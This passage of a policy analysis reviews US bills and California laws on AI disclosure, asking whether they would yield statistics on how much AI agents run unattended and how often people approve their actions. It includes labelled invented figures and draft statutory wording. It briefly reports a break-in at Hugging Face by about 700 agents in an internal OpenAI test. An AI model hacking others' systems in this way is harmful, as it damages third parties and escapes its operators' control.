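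| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | "lifecycle of the system" | Commercial release, with continuing duties | The public |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | "dangerous activity" | Discovery of the activity | The Commerce Department |
| Anthropic's draft bill | "transparent to the public about their findings" | Testing of the most powerful models | The public |

Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford announced the **AI Systems Transparency Act** on 24 September. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the bill's disclosure rules against "certain AI companies". WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency* says the rules cover data collection, safeguards for users and measures against misuse. A company might disclose that its agent collects the contents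 of a user's inbox without disclosing how many people use the agent. WGMD's account mentions no duty to report usage figures. Companies would update their disclosures when the model changes, so a rise in unattended runs wouldn't require an update.

The **AI Foundation Model Transparency Act**, from Representatives Don Beyer, Mike Lawler and Sara Jacobs, would have the FTC write the disclosure requirements after consulting other agencies. Transparency would continue throughout the "lifecycle of the system" (FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*). This phrase more likely means keeping the description of the model up to date, because FedScoop's list of the sponsors' priorities covers training data, computing power, the model's purposes and its precautions in sensitive areas. However, it could also support a rule on how people use a model after release.

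Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the **AI Incident Reporting Act** on 25 June. It would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering them, and the department would report the most serious incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The department would decide which models the bill covers. Like other incident reports, these would not cover runs in which nothing went wrong.

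Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The bill would require developers of the most powerful models to test them, publish the results, accept independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The company's description of the draft doesn't mention how models are used. Anthropic already publishes more about how customers use its agents than any of these bills would require, so it could have proposed requiring its competitors to do the same with little added burden to itself.

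The draft would also override certain state laws, including California's. If its preemption clause resembled section 9, states could lose the power to require safety-related usage statistics, without the federal law requiring them instead. A clause that displaced only existing requirements for frameworks and reports would leave states more room. In June, Anthropic had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate". It is debatable whether the draft is strong enough to meet that condition. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

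Two other bills are relevant. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Moran and Representative Ted Lieu, would require incident reports to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to outsiders, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It therefore probably would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which preceded the bill by days. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the National Security Agency a developer's "deployment plans" before release (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). These plans might describe an agent's intended permissions, but they can't include the permissions customers later grant.

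### Prospects in the next Congress

The FRONTIER Act was still before House committees in the autumn. Any of these bills that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lieu wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before then. Anthropic's draft has no legal status unless a member introduces it.

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, which improves the prospects for a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a federal limit on how strict state laws can be and is drafting his own bill on "AI testing, auditing and disclosure". The White House, however, called in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for frontier safety legislation but considers its scope and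 timing uncertain under divided government (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

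## US bills on workplace AI data and on agent providers

Bills about jobs come closer to producing regular statistics on AI use than the frontier safety bills do. But the ones that ask AI developers for usage data make providing it voluntary, and they don't mention agents. Two other bills deal with agents directly and could lead companies to keep detailed records of what an agent did, but apparently wouldn't result in published figures based on those records.

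### What companies could share under the Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) is the June discussion draft that the FRONTIER Act grew out of. Section 246, in its workforce title, would have the Secretary of Labor "enable and encourage" companies to share anonymised data on "the adoption or use of artificial intelligence in the workforce". The Secretary would run the programme through the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the official US employment figures.

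AI developers, AI deployers and other private entities could all take part. The definition of a deployer covers companies that operate AI for internal use, so the laboratory, the software firm and the hospital in the earlier example could each contribute. Their contributions would help fill the gaps in the invented return from the first section. A laboratory could also report on the agents its own staff use.

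Companies would share data "on a voluntary basis", and section 246 doesn't list which data they should share. Its one example of a statistic is the degree of AI adoption or use "for various occupations", which fits the fifth usage measure, tasks and sectors. It doesn't mention agents, delegated work or human approval.

Section 245 would fund a prize for ways to measure AI's ability to "automate or augment tasks or occupations", not how people actually use it.

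The Secretary could still ask for data on agents. Section 246 requires "uniform definitions" and formats that make companies' data comparable, and the definitions could include one for an unattended run.

Outsiders could also propose agent statistics under section 241. The Secretary would have to ask for public comments within 45 days of enactment and hold a workshop within 180 days with economists, AI experts, companies and unions. Participants would try to rank the proposals by the value of the information each would produce. The Secretary would then name at least five datasets, metrics or analyses that agencies could produce within two years at reasonable cost. A count of unattended runs could be one of them, but naming a dataset wouldn't require anyone to supply the data.

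Section 248 is another possible route to disclosure. It directs the Secretary to identify standard data elements, mainly on subjects such as hiring, earnings and skills, but also on "any other aspects" the Secretary selects.

### How the draft would protect and publish the data

The government could use the data only for statistics, not for regulatory enforcement or antitrust cases. For example, a safety regulator couldn't build a case on a developer's report that thousands of its customers' agents could make payments overnight. The government would also have to keep companies' submissions confidential and couldn't release them in response to freedom of information requests.

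The Secretary would publish machine-readable statistics at least every six months, and could combine figures from several companies. The Secretary could withhold the statistics after deciding that publishing them would hinder data collection and sharing more than help it. The Labor Department would publish a list of participants that agreed to be named. The draft authorises $7 million for the programme through 2030.

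This is closest to recurring statistics among the five kinds of legal duty in the first section, but no company would have to report.

### Survey questions and layoff notices

Section 247 takes a different route to the same subject, through government surveys. Within a year of enactment, the Census Bureau and BLS would have to add or improve questions about AI in five surveys, which cover businesses, workers and how people spend their time. The questions would seek information on:

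- the types of AI that people and organisations use;
- the occupations or tasks it affects most;
- changes in skills and training;
- "the intensity and frequency of artificial intelligence use";
- results such as time saved or better work.

The draft gives language models and simple predictive models as an example of types to distinguish. Survey designers could easily add agents as another type to get a rough estimate of the first usage measure, the share of use that is agentic.

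Surveys can reach the people and companies that use AI, whom the frontier laws don't bind. They are less suited to measuring how closely people supervise agents. A manager filling in a form probably knows that the firm has a booking agent, but not how long the agent's longest run lasted last month. The agencies would also get no extra money for the new questions.

Section 251 contains the draft's clearest requirement that companies disclose how they use AI. It would amend the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, which requires employers to give advance notice of certain mass layoffs. If AI was a "substantial factor" in a layoff, the employer would have to state this in the notice and describe the "type and usage" of the AI. The employer would also have to estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI and describe any retraining it had offered.

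A hypothetical insurer that lays off 300 people might write: "An AI agent now handles routine claims. We attribute 60% of these job losses to it." Readers would learn that the insurer uses an agent and what for, but the insurer wouldn't have to disclose how many claims the agent handles or who checks its decisions. A good-faith statement would comply even if the 60% later proved wrong.

A layoff notice, like an incident report, describes one event. An insurer that gave the same work to an agent but moved its staff to other jobs wouldn't have to file anything, so the notices couldn't show how common such agents are.

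### Where these clauses came from

The FRONTIER Act omits the workforce title, but similar clauses were already before the Senate in the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which dates from 3 December 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI workforce projections, research, and evaluations to promote AI readiness and employment*. PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, describes voluntary data sharing with the same protections, timetable and budget as section 246. It also describes nearly the same addition to layoff notices.

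The House draft probably took much of this text from an earlier bill. It refers three times to input collected or suggested under "section 101", but its own section 101 contains only definitions. The process for collecting input is in section 241.

The PREPARE Act's sponsor is Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Allwork.Space describes it as still an introduced bill, referred to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee. Two other bills also rely on government statistics:

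- The AI DATA Act would put questions on AI adoption into a Census Bureau business survey every quarter for ten years, according to Sen. Mark Kelly's office's *Kelly, Banks, Young Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track, Inform AI’s Impact*.
- The AWARE Act would require BLS to compile statistics on AI adoption. A House committee has advanced it, according to Traders Union.

Either could show how many firms use AI. The accounts of these bills don't mention separate figures for agents.

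### What employers would report about jobs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act in November 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish a report for Congress and the public, according to Warner's office (2025).

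Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* lists the contents of an employer's report:

- layoffs due to AI or automation;
- new roles created because of AI;
- positions left unfilled for reasons related to AI;
- efforts to retrain workers;
- the employer's industry code;
- any other data the Secretary of Labor considers relevant to AI's effect on the workforce.

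This is compulsory, regular and partly public, as a good usage disclosure should be. But it covers the consequences of using AI, and none of the five specific items measures usage. If a retailer's recruitment agent replaced two recruiters, the retailer would report two lost jobs. It wouldn't have to report that the agent had ranked 12,000 applicants or that people had changed only 60 of the rankings.

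The last item could change that. The Secretary could argue that the number of tasks an employer has handed to agents, and perhaps how often people review the agents' work, are relevant to AI's effect on its workforce. The tools an agent can use would be harder to connect to jobs.

The figures on jobs would also depend on judgement. An employer that cuts 100 jobs during a fall in sales, while also introducing agents, would have to decide how many of the cuts to attribute to AI, and two honest employers could give very different answers. Employers would be more likely to count their agents' runs consistently, provided the department defined a run.

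### The Workforce Transparency Act

Warner has also sponsored the bill that comes closest to having AI developers send usage data to a statistical agency. He introduced the *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (S. 4476) on 30 April 2026 with Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican. Under the bill, AI providers and their business customers "may submit" aggregated data to the Labor Department, which would administer the act through BLS.

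Unlike section 246, the bill names the data it wants:

- how use divides between broad activities, such as writing, coding, research and translation;
- how that division varies by state or metropolitan area;
- how it varies by adults' age range;
- how it changes over time.

All four items are versions of the fifth usage measure. According to the bill's findings, policymakers lack "timely and standardized information about how artificial intelligence systems are being used", but none of the items would show whether a person or an agent carried out the steps of a task.

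The bill measures use in "interactions", which could hide much of what agents do. Suppose one customer asks Model X to explain a line of code, and another tells it to repair a whole program, which takes three hours and 400 actions. If each request is one interaction, they would count equally in the statistics. The Labor Department could reduce this problem through its guidance on standard formats. The bill's list of data also begins with "including", so a company could choose to send figures on unattended runs.

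Some of the most useful data could be missing because a participant may not submit information that its contracts, or even its own policies, commit it to protecting. Business customers often negotiate such terms, and their agents may have the widest permissions. The data could therefore describe consumers' use of chatbots much better than companies' use of agents. The bill covers systems available to consumers or businesses, so it would also exclude models that a developer uses only internally.

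The department would publish a database and report to Congress every year, without attributing data to any company. Hiding which company the data came from may be difficult if few take part. With only two participants, each could subtract its own figures from the total to learn its competitor's, so the department might have to publish less detail. The data would be at least 91 days old when a company submitted them, though a new participant could provide up to two years of past data.

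A company that shared no data would face no penalty, and federal agencies couldn't draw an "adverse inference" from that. The Secretary could only seek a court order, and only against a participant that had knowingly and wilfully misrepresented its data.

The table applies the four questions to the proposals that would have companies supply data themselves.

| Proposal | What it covers | When it applies | Who receives the information | Who is bound |
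|---|---|---|---|---|
| House draft, section 246 | AI adoption and use at work | No schedule for companies; statistics every six months | BLS; the public in aggregate | Nobody: developers, deployers and others may take part |
| House draft, section 251 | AI's part in a mass layoff | With the layoff notice | Whoever receives the notice | Employers that must give notice |
| Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI's effects on jobs | Quarterly | The Labor Department; Congress and the public through its report | Major companies and federal agencies |
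| Workforce Transparency Act | Use by activity, place, age and time | When a company chooses | The Labor Department; the public in aggregate | Nobody: AI providers and business customers may take part |

### The AI AGENT Act's registry and records

Warner's third bill concerns agents that act for consumers online. The stated purpose of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 5051, is to promote competition and reduce the cost of switching between online services. Warner released a draft on 29 June and introduced the bill on 21 July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

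Users could authorise a "custodial user agent" to act for them, and large online platforms would have to give it access. For example, a small company's agent could compare prices and place orders on a large shopping site, even if the company running the site would prefer customers to use its own agent. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, writes that truly independent agents could counterbalance the power of online platforms.

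The bill would lead to three kinds of record. The first is a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) registry, in which sellers of agent software would certify their privacy and security protections, according to CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents*. The registry could show how many approved providers exist, but each provider would be a single entry regardless of how many users it has.

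The bill would also link each agent to its user. An agent would have to show websites that it had valid authorisation, according to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the bill from Sen. Mark Warner's office. A platform that received this proof on every visit could count how many of its orders came from agents. That count would be a good measure of agentic use on one website, but the summary doesn't mention a duty to make or publish it.

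The most detailed record would go to the user. Under the June draft, agents would keep a record of their actions in real time and give it to the person they act for, according to a section-by-section summary from Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026). A hypothetical record might show that an agent searched for flights at 9:02, asked for approval at 9:06 and paid at 9:07. Each record would cover only what an agent did for one user, so it would not show how agents are used across the country.

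Added up across millions of users, these records could supply most of the six usage measures for consumer agents, but the public summaries of the bill don't make anyone responsible for adding them up. The FTC might be able to require totals as a condition of registration, depending on how much discretion the final text gave it. The bill would also restrict commercial use of personal data, and providers might cite that restriction as a reason not to analyse the records.

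Warner cited the Hugging Face break-in when he introduced the bill. The registry probably wouldn't have recorded the roughly 700 agents that carried out the attack, because OpenAI was running them in an internal test and no consumer had authorised them.

### Evidence under the AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act would make companies liable for hacking by agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced it on 1 October, after a hearing on the Hugging Face break-in. It would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, to two groups, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*:

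- operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking;
- developers that fail to build in reasonable safeguards although they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack.

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could also sue to stop such conduct. The published accounts of the bill describe no duty to report usage or keep records.

Liability could still give companies a reason to record several of the usage measures, at least for agents that could do serious damage. If the hospital's booking agent broke into an insurer's computers, prosecutors would want to know what permissions it had, how long it had run and whether anyone was watching. The hospital and the software firm would each be in a better position if their logs showed sensible limits and prompt intervention.

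The same logs could also hurt a developer, because records of 40 earlier attempts to break into other systems would be strong evidence that it knew about the danger. A cautious lawyer might advise measuring less, although the words "had reason to know" make ignorance a weaker defence.

Some companies may instead try to shift the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms might shift some of the financial loss, but they wouldn't by themselves give customers the provider's logs.

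A trial could make some of these records public, as California's lawsuit against OpenAI has begun to do. The records would describe agents that had caused trouble, and a court would have no reason to publish regular totals for ordinary agent runs.

| Record | Who would hold it | Would it become a published statistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Registry entry | The FTC | At most a count of approved providers |
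| Proof that a user authorised an agent | The online platform | Only if the platform chose to count and publish |
| Record of an agent's actions | The user, and probably the provider | No duty mentioned |
| Logs kept in case of a lawsuit | The developer or operator | No, though some could appear in court documents |

### Voluntary or compulsory reporting

The Workforce Transparency Act explains its voluntary design in its findings, which state that voluntary sharing can improve education policy and economic planning without exposing trade secrets or personal data. The findings also state that a federal framework that encourages participation can reduce differences between states and provide "a level playing field" among AI providers.

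The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, because an AI provider's usage data contain information about its customers' businesses. The claim about a level playing field is weaker. A company that shares its data has to prepare them, while a competitor that doesn't share can still read the published results. Requiring all providers to share data would treat them more equally.

PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Aims to Map AI’s Impact on US Workforce* reports that Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, presented the PREPARE Act as a way to improve policymaking, not to regulate AI directly. "Informed policy starts with good data," he said. The bill would rely partly on voluntary reporting but make disclosure compulsory for layoffs.

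Hawley gave the main argument for compulsory reporting when he introduced the Job Impacts Clarity Act, saying that people need "an accurate understanding of how AI is affecting our workforce". Voluntary figures can mislead if the companies that take part differ from those that don't. The House draft addresses this by directing the Secretary to look for selection bias and reduce it, but statistical methods can only partly correct for the absence of a very large company.

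A small example shows the problem. **The companies and figures are invented.**

| Developer | Interactions | Share that is coding |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 million | 50% |
| B | 30 million | 20% |
| C | 10 million | 10% |

When all three take part, coding makes up 37% of interactions. If A leaves the programme, the published share falls to 17.5%, although nobody has changed how they use AI. An analyst who didn't know that A had left might conclude that demand for coding agents had fallen sharply.

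Critics of voluntary safety commitments have a similar worry. At the Senate hearing on 30 September, Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, said that companies could simply stop being "morally bound" by a White House safety pledge, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Chris Painter, METR's president, urged companies and the government to publish more about AI capabilities, incidents and how well safeguards work. Reporting on how well safeguards work would probably require usage data, though neither Blumenthal nor Painter was discussing labour statistics.

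Hawley himself doubts that disclosure is enough. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he expects developers would "pay a little bit more attention" to how they train their models if they knew they would be liable for what their agents did. He may be right, but liability takes effect mainly after someone has been harmed, and Congress wouldn't learn from it whether people were supervising agents less.

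Compulsory reporting wouldn't guarantee good data either. A required estimate of how many layoffs AI caused could be less reliable than a voluntary count taken from logs. A reporting requirement would work best for facts that companies can already count and that have fixed definitions. Congress could make submission compulsory and still keep section 246's limits on how officials use the data, because those limits don't depend on submission being voluntary.

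The House draft would require the Secretary to report to Congress within two years of enactment on how many companies had taken part, how good their data were and what had prevented better analysis. The report would provide some evidence on whether a duty is necessary. If the largest AI developers had not taken part, it would be hard to argue that encouragement was enough.

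## Researchers' proposals and the clause a legislature would have to write

Researchers have been asking governments to collect usage data since at least 2024. The proposals below list subjects to report on but leave the legal wording to legislatures, and they include little on how closely people supervise agents. California law already requires a count of how often companion chatbots refer users to crisis services. A single sentence of law could require a count of agent use, but the figures would depend heavily on how its terms were defined.

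### What researchers have asked for

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, want governments to link usage data with incident reports, which would supply the total number of runs that the reports lack. They suggest nine data points that governments could start requesting and give the benefits and drawbacks of each. The most relevant is the "degree of tool use" in AI applications, such as access to a web browser, which they would use to assess how autonomously AI could operate. They warn that companies may regard the specific tools as proprietary.

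Under their list, the company hosting a model would usually report the volume of use and the sectors it comes from, and the company that built the application would report tool use. In the hospital example, the laboratory would report how many requests it received, and the software firm would report that its booking agent uses a browser.

Stein and colleagues discuss both voluntary requests and compulsory reporting. Their model for compulsory reporting is the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys. A government with that power might be able to add questions about agents without passing an AI law. The paper doesn't draft those questions.

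*Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers publish standard reports at regular intervals. The idea comes from social media. Google began reporting government requests to remove content in 2010, and 88 technology companies had published transparency reports by 2021. New voluntary reporting then fell steeply. The companies also chose their own metrics, which made the reports hard to compare.

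The EU's Digital Services Act made such reports compulsory for large platforms and specified more of what they must contain. X, formerly Twitter, had to disclose that it had over 2,000 content moderators for English but no more than two for each of several other languages, including Dutch and Polish. A company choosing its own metrics would have little reason to publish that comparison.

SB 53 also calls its document a "transparency report", but doesn't set the regular schedule that the term implies in social media. Bommasani and colleagues wanted outsiders to choose the contents, and every company to use the same format and explain how it calculated each figure. Those principles would suit usage statistics well.

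### What the transparency index measures

They based the contents on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 items of public information. The California Report used the same index to show how little developers disclosed about the impact of their models. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The two averages aren't directly comparable, because the researchers replaced more than half of the items and scored some different companies.

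Companies scored an average of 25% on usage data, one of the weakest subjects. Google, Meta, xAI and three others scored zero, OpenAI scored 20% and Anthropic 60%. No company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. The scores cover models from the first half of 2025, so they predate Anthropic's 2026 studies of agents.

A developer can earn a point on the index by saying that it lacks a figure and naming the company that has it. IBM and Writer, which scored 80% and 100% on usage data, both said that they lacked information from the businesses running their models, so some of their points probably reflect those statements rather than usage figures.

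The table compares the six usage measures with the closest items in the two lists.

| Usage measure | Stein and colleagues | Index by Wan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Share of use that is agentic | Degree of tool use | None |
| Length of unattended runs | None | None |
| Share of actions a person approves | None | None |
| Tools and permissions granted | Degree of tool use | Agent protocols the model supports |
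| Tasks and sectors | Use by sector; intended use of a request | Use by category; largest business and government users |
| Human interventions or stops | None | None |

Agent protocols are technical standards for connecting a model to tools or other agents, so that item describes the model, not its use. Neither list includes any of the three measures of how closely people supervise agents. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* comes closer by calling for evidence on how people review an agent's actions.

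None of the three proposals includes statutory wording. The index is the most precise, because each item has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. One item covers "what portion of usage is consumer versus enterprise", but only for channels where the developer has usage data, a limit that a legislature could adapt.

Lack of awareness probably doesn't explain why the laws omit these figures, because Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, also co-wrote the California Report and the EU's Code of Practice. Voluntary reporting looks unlikely to fill the gap. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% in 2024.

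### California's count of crisis referrals

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots such as Replika. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the operator must refer them to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline (California Board of Behavioral Sciences, 2026).

From 1 July 2027, each operator must also report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The enacted text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text*, requires the report to include "the number of times the operator has issued a crisis service provider referral notification" in the previous calendar year. The operator must also describe its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. The office posts data from the reports on its website, according to Health Law Advisor's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*.

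On the four questions, SB 243 differs from every frontier law in imposing a duty that covers use, applies every year, and results in published figures. The duty binds the chatbot's operator, which may not be the company that developed the underlying model.

The legislature also chose a figure that companies can count fairly easily, because an operator's own system can log each referral. A California Legislature analysis of what appears to be an earlier version of the bill describes two other figures: how often the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Both depend on interpreting a conversation, so operators with different detection software could report very different numbers for the same conversations.

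An operator whose software misses most users in distress will issue fewer referrals, so the count may make it look safer than a careful competitor. Operators also don't have to report their number of users or conversations, so readers can't calculate a referral rate.

The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims advises that operators will need logs that can produce an accurate count, and may have to change their contracts with chatbot suppliers. Disclosure rules for agents would probably require similar changes, so companies would need enough notice. Read literally, SB 243 requires a report filed in July 2027 to cover all of 2026.

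### A sentence to add to SB 53

Suppose California wanted similar figures for agents and added one item to SB 53's list of what a transparency report must contain. **This sentence is an illustration and comes from no bill.**

> For each calendar quarter, the developer shall disclose the number of sessions on the frontier model, the number that were agent sessions, the number of agent sessions that lasted over an hour without human input, and the share of agents' actions that a person approved.

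The sentence covers the first three usage measures and includes totals, but a developer could comply with it and still publish figures that mean very little. The invented quarterly return for Model X shows why each term needs a definition.

The clause would have to define an agent. In the return, 62% of sessions in the developer's own products involved tools. Suppose that in more than a third of those sessions, the model made a single web search and then answered. If an agent session required at least two tool actions in a row without a new message from a person, the share might fall to 38%. The broader definition, which counts any session with tool use, is easier to apply and harder to avoid, but it treats a quick search the same as an agent that sends email. A legislature could use the broader definition and also require figures for the most sensitive tools. For Model X, those would be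 9% of sessions for email and 0.4% for payments.

Counting sessions could mislead, because a customer might keep one session open all day and give the agent five long tasks. The return instead counts runs, of which 41,000 out of 34 million lasted over an hour. A law would have to define when a run ends. If the developer's software restarted every agent after 50 minutes, and each restart counted as a new run, the 41,000 would fall to zero without any change in supervision. The definition should therefore treat the work as one run until it ends or a person sends another message, even if the agent restarts or passes part of the task to another agent.

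**Human approval.** For Model X, people approved 22% of actions one by one, a standing permission covered 61%, and the other 17% had only an automatic check. The developer could defensibly report an approval rate of 22% or 83%, depending on whether it counted the standing permission. Requiring all three figures would solve this. The share of actions that people refused would also be useful.

SB 53 ties its transparency reports to releases, so the new sentence would need its own deadline, such as 45 days after each quarter. A yearly deadline like the one in SB 243 would take less work to meet, but an annual total would hide rapid changes, such as the rise in long runs of Model X from 20,000 to 41,000 between two quarters. The developer should also report a total for all its frontier models, because customers who switch to a newer model would otherwise appear to have stopped using agents.

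**Agents that another firm runs.** SB 53 binds only the developer, which often can't tell which of its customers' requests belong to the same run. The law could let the developer answer "unknown" if it explained why and identified who had the information, much as the index does. The law could also follow SB 243 and bind the operator, such as the software firm behind the booking agent. That would produce better figures but require reports from many more companies. A third option would be to have customers' software attach a common run identifier to each request. Stein and colleagues recommend identifiers for agents, although mainly to show people when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is accountable.

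If the laboratory and the software firm both reported, the same overnight run could appear twice, so their figures would have to stay separate. No reporting arrangement would cover open models that people run on their own computers.

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. The developer of Model X could argue that its total of 34 million runs would help competitors estimate its sales. If it removed the total, readers would see 41,000 long runs but couldn't calculate what share of all runs that was. If it published only percentages, readers would see long runs rise from 0.06% to 0.12% of all runs but wouldn't know how many there were. The law could forbid developers from redacting these totals but let them round the numbers, which would hide little of importance to the public. More detailed tables would need more protection, because a figure for a small industry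 could reveal a single customer's activity.

With these choices, the sentence becomes a short section. **This version is also an illustration.**

> (1) Within 45 days after each calendar quarter, a large frontier developer shall publish the number of runs on its frontier models, the number in which a model used a tool, and the number of those that lasted over one hour.
>
> (2) It shall also publish the share of tool actions that a person approved individually, the share that a standing permission allowed, and the share that only an automatic check allowed.
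>
> (3) A run begins with a person's instruction and continues, through any restart or transfer to another agent, until the work ends or a person sends another message.
>
> (4) The developer shall report figures for its own products and its customers' products separately, explain its methods, and state which figures it cannot determine, why, and who holds the information.
>
> (5) The developer may round these totals but may not redact them.

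Under the section, a run would count as long even if the agent spent six hours waiting for a file to arrive and did almost nothing else. The section also doesn't make clear whether a scheduled task that starts every night begins with "a person's instruction". Products change faster than statutes, so the legislature might do better to set the subjects of disclosure itself and let an agency update the definitions, as section 246 of the Great American AI Act draft would do for voluntary data.

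### Whether the First Amendment would allow it

A developer that didn't want to publish these figures would probably argue that the law violated the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to compel companies to speak. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a company to disclose factual and uncontroversial information about its own goods or services. This approach comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising.

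Two later cases made disclosure laws harder to defend, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In 2018, the Supreme Court ruled against a California law that required crisis pregnancy centres to make disclosures about their services. It refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion was a highly controversial topic. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a law requiring social media companies to report on their content moderation policies using categories the state had chosen. Lawfare notes that the lower court had allowed the law under *Zauderer*.

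A developer could compare the usage section with the law in *X Corp.*, since both require regular reports in categories set by the state. But a company reporting on hate speech has to take a position on what hate speech is, which is politically disputed. A developer can report how many runs lasted over an hour by defining a run and timing each one.

This defence could be weaker if the law required a count of "unsupervised" or "unsafe" runs, because the developer could object that the state was forcing it to criticise its own product. A count of "runs that lasted over one hour" avoids that judgement. The developer might still argue that AI safety has become a controversial subject, but if that were enough, a company could escape almost any disclosure law by pointing to a political debate about its industry.

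### The challenge to California's training-data law

The closest current case concerns AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against the company during the case, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

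District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law in March 2026. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they tell actual or potential customers about what they are buying, according to a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Courts apply a middle level of scrutiny to such speech, which is stricter than *Zauderer* but much easier for a state to satisfy than the strictest test. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI came closest to succeeding on its free speech claim. The judge decided only that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win, so his ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional.

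This reasoning would support disclosure of some usage figures more than others. A business choosing an agent might well want to know how often people approve its payments. It would have less use for the total number of runs, so the state might need to defend requiring that figure mainly as a way to detect risks.

xAI also claimed that the law would expose its trade secrets, but the judge found its arguments too general. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their summaries without apparent difficulty, which made xAI's claim harder to believe. Anthropic's studies of Claude Code could have a similar effect on a claim that run lengths or approval rates are secret. Totals are different, because companies publish so little about their volume of use. A developer with specific evidence that competitors could exploit its totals would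 have a stronger case than xAI's.

xAI's third claim was that forced disclosure would take its property without compensation. Mondaq considers the law's application to older systems worth watching, because their developers built them without knowing that they would have to publish a summary. A usage law could avoid much of this problem by covering only quarters that begin after it passes.

The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. The judges appeared sceptical of the company's arguments and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). The court hadn't published a decision by 28 November, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

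A November ruling on California's climate laws is a useful comparison. The Ninth Circuit let the state require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and financial risks from climate change, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

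A developer can measure its own agents directly, much as a company can measure its own emissions. Figures on customers' agents are more like figures on indirect emissions, which depend on what other businesses do. The comparison is loose, and a court could treat AI differently, but it suggests that a legislature should write the disclosure requirement for a developer's own products so that it could survive if a court struck down the rest.

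If the Ninth Circuit rules for California in the xAI case, a state defending a usage law would have a recent precedent on AI disclosure. If xAI wins because the court applies the strictest test, the existing transparency reports could face similar challenges. Even if a state won in court, Congress could still preempt its usage law.
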